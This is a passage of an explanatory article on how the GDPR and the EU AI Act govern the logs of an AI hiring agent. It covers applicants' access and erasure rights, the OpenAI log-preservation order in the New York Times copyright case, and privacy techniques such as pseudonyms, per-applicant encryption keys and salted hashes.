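Consent would be a poor alternative because applicants may feel unable to refuse, and the log would be incomplete if anyone withdrew consent during the hiring round.

The provider needs its own legal basis for some of its data processing. It is normally a processor, but it has its own duties to keep logs and study them for product monitoring. For those purposes it is probably a controller, the GDPR's term for an organisation that decides why and how to process data.

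A legal basis for keeping a log doesn't cover every later use. The GDPR's purpose limitation principle forbids using data in a way incompatible with the purpose for which a company collected it. Training is the most tempting reuse because an agent's log contains complete tasks with their results. According to the Data Protection Commission's December statement, several companies had planned to train models on data that agents and similar tools extract from private messages, but have now committed not to. The Commission considers training on private communications incompatible with the GDPR.

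The statement doesn't mention logs, but copying a private message into a log first can hardly make the training lawful. It is less clear whether an applicant's email to a company's jobs mailbox counts as private communication. The Commission also reminds people that they can opt out of training, but this does little to protect a referee who has never heard of the agent. A provider can avoid most of these problems by training on invented applications and using real logs only to find faults and monitor the product.

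### Minimisation starts before the log

Under the data minimisation principle, personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Because the data must be adequate, a log can also contain too little of it. A log with only the 400 scores would contain far less personal data, but nobody could use it to find the page that failed to load.

The best time to minimise data is before the agent reads it, because leaving a page out of the log doesn't undo its influence on the score. An employer that doesn't want applicants' holiday photos in its log should stop the agent from opening their social media profiles. For training data, the EDPB's scraping draft similarly suggests that companies first define precise criteria for what they collect and exclude websites that typically contain unsuitable data, then filter or pseudonymise what remains.

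The provider could limit the screening agent's searches to professional registers and employers' websites. The program could also remove photographs, home addresses and dates of birth from CVs before passing them to the model. The model would then receive less personal data, and the log could keep a complete copy of its input for inspectors to see.

This makes the agent less useful for open-ended research. It also removes information that an equality body may need, such as applicants' ages. The employer can keep dates of birth in a separate file that the agent can't open, then combine them with the scores when somebody checks for bias.

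### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. A legal obligation under Article 6 is not enough by itself. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 (case C-184/20) that the prohibition also covers data that reveal such information indirectly. Applicants often volunteer sensitive data, for example by mentioning a union post or an illness that explains a gap in employment, so a log of 400 CVs and the related web pages will almost certainly contain some.

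The exceptions cover only parts of the log. One allows processing that is necessary for legal claims, which suits a restricted archive of rejected applications better than routine monitoring. Another covers duties under employment law. A third covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, which would not include a referee's remark about an applicant's depression.

Filtering before the model runs is again the best protection, but no filter catches everything. Suppose a mention of an applicant's illness gets through and the model's summary lists it as a weakness. Deleting that sentence from the log would protect the applicant's privacy but destroy the best evidence of discrimination. The employer should move the sentence to restricted storage and use it only to investigate and to settle any claim.

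Checking for bias can also require sensitive data. For example, a monitor can't detect whether the agent disadvantages disabled people without data on who is disabled. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions. The Commission's proposal for the July 2026 amendment extended that permission in a new Article 4a, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The firm says the data protection authorities supported the aim of making the Act easier to implement, but warned that some of the simplifications could weaken fundamental rights. Age and parental leave are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data in Article 9, so checking for bias on those two grounds normally doesn't require this permission. Maternity leave is a harder case because it can reveal a pregnancy,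 which is health data.

### What a rejected applicant can obtain

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled on access to log data in *Pankki S* (2023), case C-579/21. An employee of a Finnish bank who was also its customer learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. After the bank dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank said it had been checking for a conflict of interest involving a debtor who shared his surname, but refused to name the employees.

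The Court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations. He could obtain the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively and the employees' rights were taken into account. The Court reasoned that the person concerned can use log data to see how often and how intensively someone consulted a file, and so check whether the stated purpose was the real one. A company may therefore have to provide a copy of the information in its logs. It made no difference that he had worked for the bank or that the consultations took place before the GDPR applied.

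The judgment is about people reading a file, but most of its reasoning also fits an agent:

| Information in the log | Can applicant no. 138 obtain it? |
|---|---|
| When the agent opened the application, and for what purpose | Yes |
| The summary of the CV and the score of 61 | Yes, because assessments of a person are personal data |
| The page that failed to load | Probably, as context for the score |
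| The search company that received the applicant's name | Yes, as a recipient of the data |
| The name of the HR manager who approved the ranking | Normally not |
| Other applicants' scores | Not in a form that identifies them |

The Court noted that some personal data result from empty fields, where missing information itself reveals something about a person. In such cases, the context is essential for understanding the data. The entry on the failed page, "Last job not confirmed", is an example, since an applicant who sees only those words can't know that a web server was slow.

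The restriction on names protects employees, so an employer can't use it to hide which agent or model version read a file. A version number reveals little, though the provider might object that the identity of the agent or version is a trade secret.

Application no. 212 is harder because the log contains a page about somebody else. The applicant needs to see enough of the page to prove the mix-up, but the stranger has a right to privacy. According to the Court, a company should look for a way to share data that respects other people's rights, and weighing those rights should not lead it to withhold everything. The employer could disclose the page's address and the stranger's job title and black out the rest.

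An applicant who distrusts the employer's answer can complain to the data protection authority, which can demand any information it needs. To meet such a demand, and to answer applicants' requests within the GDPR's normal deadline of one month, the employer must be able to find every log entry about one person.

The Commission's proposed changes could make such requests harder by letting companies refuse people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might use this ground to refuse a rejected applicant who is looking for evidence of discrimination. Under the current text, the Court decided in case C-307/22 that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted it for a claim against the dentist. The Parliament and the Council should make clear that preparing a discrimination claim is not abuse.

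### Erasure, correction and the right to keep data

Append-only storage is good for evidence but can conflict with the right to erasure. The conflict is limited while the employer still needs the log, because Article 17 of the GDPR makes exceptions for processing that is necessary for a legal obligation or for legal claims. If applicant no. 138 asks for erasure after two months, the employer can refuse for the entries that the AI Act requires it to keep. It has to delete anything that neither exception covers, such as a page about a relative that did not affect the score.

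The legal claims exception can also justify keeping data on people who haven't complained. If most of the other applicants had their scores erased, someone who did complain would have few scores to compare theirs with. This is a good reason to keep scores until the deadline for claims has passed, but not to keep every applicant's web pages.

People have a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, but not to processing based on a legal obligation. If someone objects, the employer must stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue or needs the data for legal claims.

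Applicants can also use the GDPR to prevent deletion. Under Article 18, a person who needs data for a legal claim can require a company to keep it even if the company no longer needs it. This only helps a rejected applicant who makes the request before the employer deletes the log.

Correction needs a different solution. If the agent wrote "last job not confirmed" and the applicant had held the job, the statement is false, but the log accurately records that the agent made it. Overwriting the entry would remove the explanation for the low score. The employer should add a correction linked to the original entry and make sure anyone who opens the original also sees the correction.

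Once no grounds for keeping the data remain, the employer must erase it. Storage that makes erasure impossible would break the law, so the system needs a deletion method from the start.

### Logs as a record of employees

The same log shows what the HR manager typed, when she worked and how quickly she approved the invitations. The CJEU confirmed in *Pankki S* that entries identifying the employees who consulted a file are those employees' personal data. The HR manager could therefore ask for a copy of the entries about herself.

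An agent's log reveals more about the user than the logs of most office software. A word processor's log may show that someone edited a letter for an hour, while an agent's log contains each instruction the user gave, including clumsy first attempts and perhaps a question about a private matter. An employer could use the agent's log to calculate a daily productivity score without installing new software.

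Article 88 of the GDPR allows member states to set stricter rules for employment, so the limits vary by country. In Germany, for example, the works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

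The log has to record who approved the ranking, so it can't leave employees out. But the employer can replace names with staff codes and give the list of codes to someone outside the HR manager's reporting line, who looks up a name only after a complaint or incident. The employer should also ban individual performance reports based on the log, ideally in an agreement with the works council. Letting employees use a separate agent for private questions would keep much of the most personal material out of the log.

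### Providers, authorities and other outsiders

The provider's staff can read logs on its servers unless access is restricted. Under the GDPR, the employer's contract must limit what the provider does with the data. It should also specify who at the provider may read full content, for what reason, and how each access is recorded. The provider may also use subcontractors. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, alleging that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The claim is unproven, but before an employer sends 400 CVs, it should ask its provider whether people at other companies could review them.

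Market surveillance authorities have a stronger claim to access under Article 21 of the AI Act, and they must treat the information as confidential, but that doesn't justify sending them everything. An authority investigating whether the agent logged all its tool calls may need the metadata of the entire run but the content for only a few applicants.

Requests from courts outside the EU are more difficult. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign judgment that requires a company to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The company may still have another lawful ground for the transfer. A US provider can therefore face a court that demands data and a European authority that objects.

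### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A lawsuit can quickly override promises to delete data, as a dispute in New York showed. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and the news publishers later asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting ChatGPT logs that might contain copied articles. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to order OpenAI to keep all the logs, but she asked whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them.

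The judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* found the company's later answers inadequate and, on 13 May 2025, ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025). The order applied from then on, even when a user asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI normally deletes a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user removes it. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), explained that the order to keep deleted chats affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models without a "zero data retention" agreement. It did not affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or businesses with such an agreement, whose data OpenAI never stored. OpenAI kept the affected chats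 in a separate system open only to a small legal and security team. Affected users could no longer have their chats deleted, but the order didn't give the publishers access to them.

The day after the order, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reconsider, because complying meant disregarding legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. In June it appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, arguing that no evidence justified such a sweeping measure (OpenAI, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2025). Stein rejected the appeal. He considered it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025). That inference seems a better reason for preserving a sample of chats than all of them.

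OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the court approved in October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to preserve future logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed, wherever the users were.

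In January 2026 the court upheld separate orders requiring OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI holds tens of billions of chats in the ordinary course of business. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI writes that it masked private information and restricted copying and printing. Ten days after the ruling, Judge Wang called the extent of the redaction "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo it and redact less heavily, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (2026). In March she ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs and put off a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's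 Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The publishers renewed their request for sanctions in July. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, even after the preservation order, and that its redactions made the sample "unusable". They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. These are one side's allegations, and the case was still going on in autumn 2026. OpenAI's privacy arguments may be valid, though they also served its interests as a defendant.

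The case is about a chatbot, but two of its problems also affect agents. Zero data retention completely protected business customers. An employer with a high-risk agent can't choose it for the whole system, because the AI Act requires a log. The employer could have the model company store nothing and keep the model's inputs and outputs in the agent's own log. This is better for privacy, but the model company would then have no copy that could be used to detect a falsified log.

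The order also covered far more people than the dispute did, partly because OpenAI hadn't shown that it could separate the relevant data. An agent's log should let the employer suspend deletion for a single vacancy. If applicant no. 138 sues, the employer can keep the records from that hiring round and go on deleting the others on schedule.

### Redaction, pseudonyms and deleted keys

Technical measures can reduce the conflict between privacy and evidence, but most of them destroy some evidence:

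| Measure | Benefit for applicants | Evidence it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction at capture | The log never contains the removed text | Whatever the program removed, permanently |
| Pseudonyms | A reader of the log doesn't immediately see who an entry is about | None while the list of names exists; afterwards, the link to a person |
| Separate encrypted content | Few people can read CVs and web pages | None, unless someone loses the key |
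| Deleting the key | Copies in backups become unreadable too | All the content under that key |
| Keeping only a hash | The text itself is gone | What the text was, unless someone else has a copy |

Redaction at capture means the program removes personal details before it writes a log entry. This works well for passwords and bank details, which no investigator is likely to need. It is risky for anything that could have affected a score. If the program blacks out "parental leave" in the log after the model has read it, an inspector can see a low score but not the likely reason. Rerunning the model on the redacted text would also give it a different input. Redacting the text before the model reads it avoids both problems.

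Pseudonyms replace a name with a code such as "applicant 138", while a separate list connects codes to names. The employer needs the list to answer requests for access, so it should keep the list at least as long as the evidence. Replacing names in the main log does little to hide an applicant's identity if the stored CV still contains the name, and even without a name, a job title and two employers may identify someone. Replacing names can also hide discrimination, because an investigator would need the original names to prove that the model gave lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names.

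Pseudonymised data remain personal data for the employer that holds the list linking codes to applicants. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) that such data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. This might apply to a provider that receives only metadata with applicant codes, but not to one that also stores the CVs.

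The employer can store applicants' content separately from the main log and encrypt it. The main log holds times, tool names, versions and applicant codes. A second store holds the CVs, web pages, summaries and scores, and the program encrypts each applicant's material with a different key. An engineer looking for a fault can read the main log without seeing a CV. Opening an applicant's content could require two people, for example one from HR and one from the data protection office.

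When the retention period ends, the employer destroys the keys. The encrypted text can then stay in append-only storage, but nobody can read it. Whether an authority accepts this as erasure will probably depend on how strong the encryption is and whether every copy of the keys is gone. If a recruiter has an unencrypted export on a laptop, the data in it will still be readable.

Separate keys also require some care with shared entries. The final ranking concerns all 400 people, so it should contain only codes and pointers, with each score stored under the applicant's own key. Otherwise, the employer couldn't erase one person's score without losing everyone's. Before destroying the keys, the employer can calculate and keep average scores for large groups, because a sufficiently general average identifies nobody. An equality body could use these averages to look for long-term patterns, but not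 to reopen an individual case.

Hashes also need protection. A hash can't be turned back into text directly, but anyone can hash a guess and compare the results. A computer can try all 101 possible scores from 0 to 100, or the about 22,000 possible dates of birth in a 60-year range, in a fraction of a second. The GDPR test is whether someone is reasonably likely to identify the person, so a hash linked to applicant 138 can remain personal data after the employer has deleted the text.

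The usual remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt, to the text before computing the hash, and store that number with the encrypted content. Once the employer destroys the key, guessing the text no longer works. The hash chain stays valid, so an inspector can still check that nobody has removed or reordered entries. But if applicant no. 212 has kept a copy of the web page about the stranger, nobody can use the hash to prove that the agent read that version.

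For the screening agent, the best combination is to filter the input before the model reads it, use codes in the main log, encrypt each applicant's content separately and salt the hashes. Until the keys are deleted, an investigator can reconstruct everything the model received. Afterwards, the log can still show that the agent scored application no. 138 at 10:45:30, but not that the score was 61.
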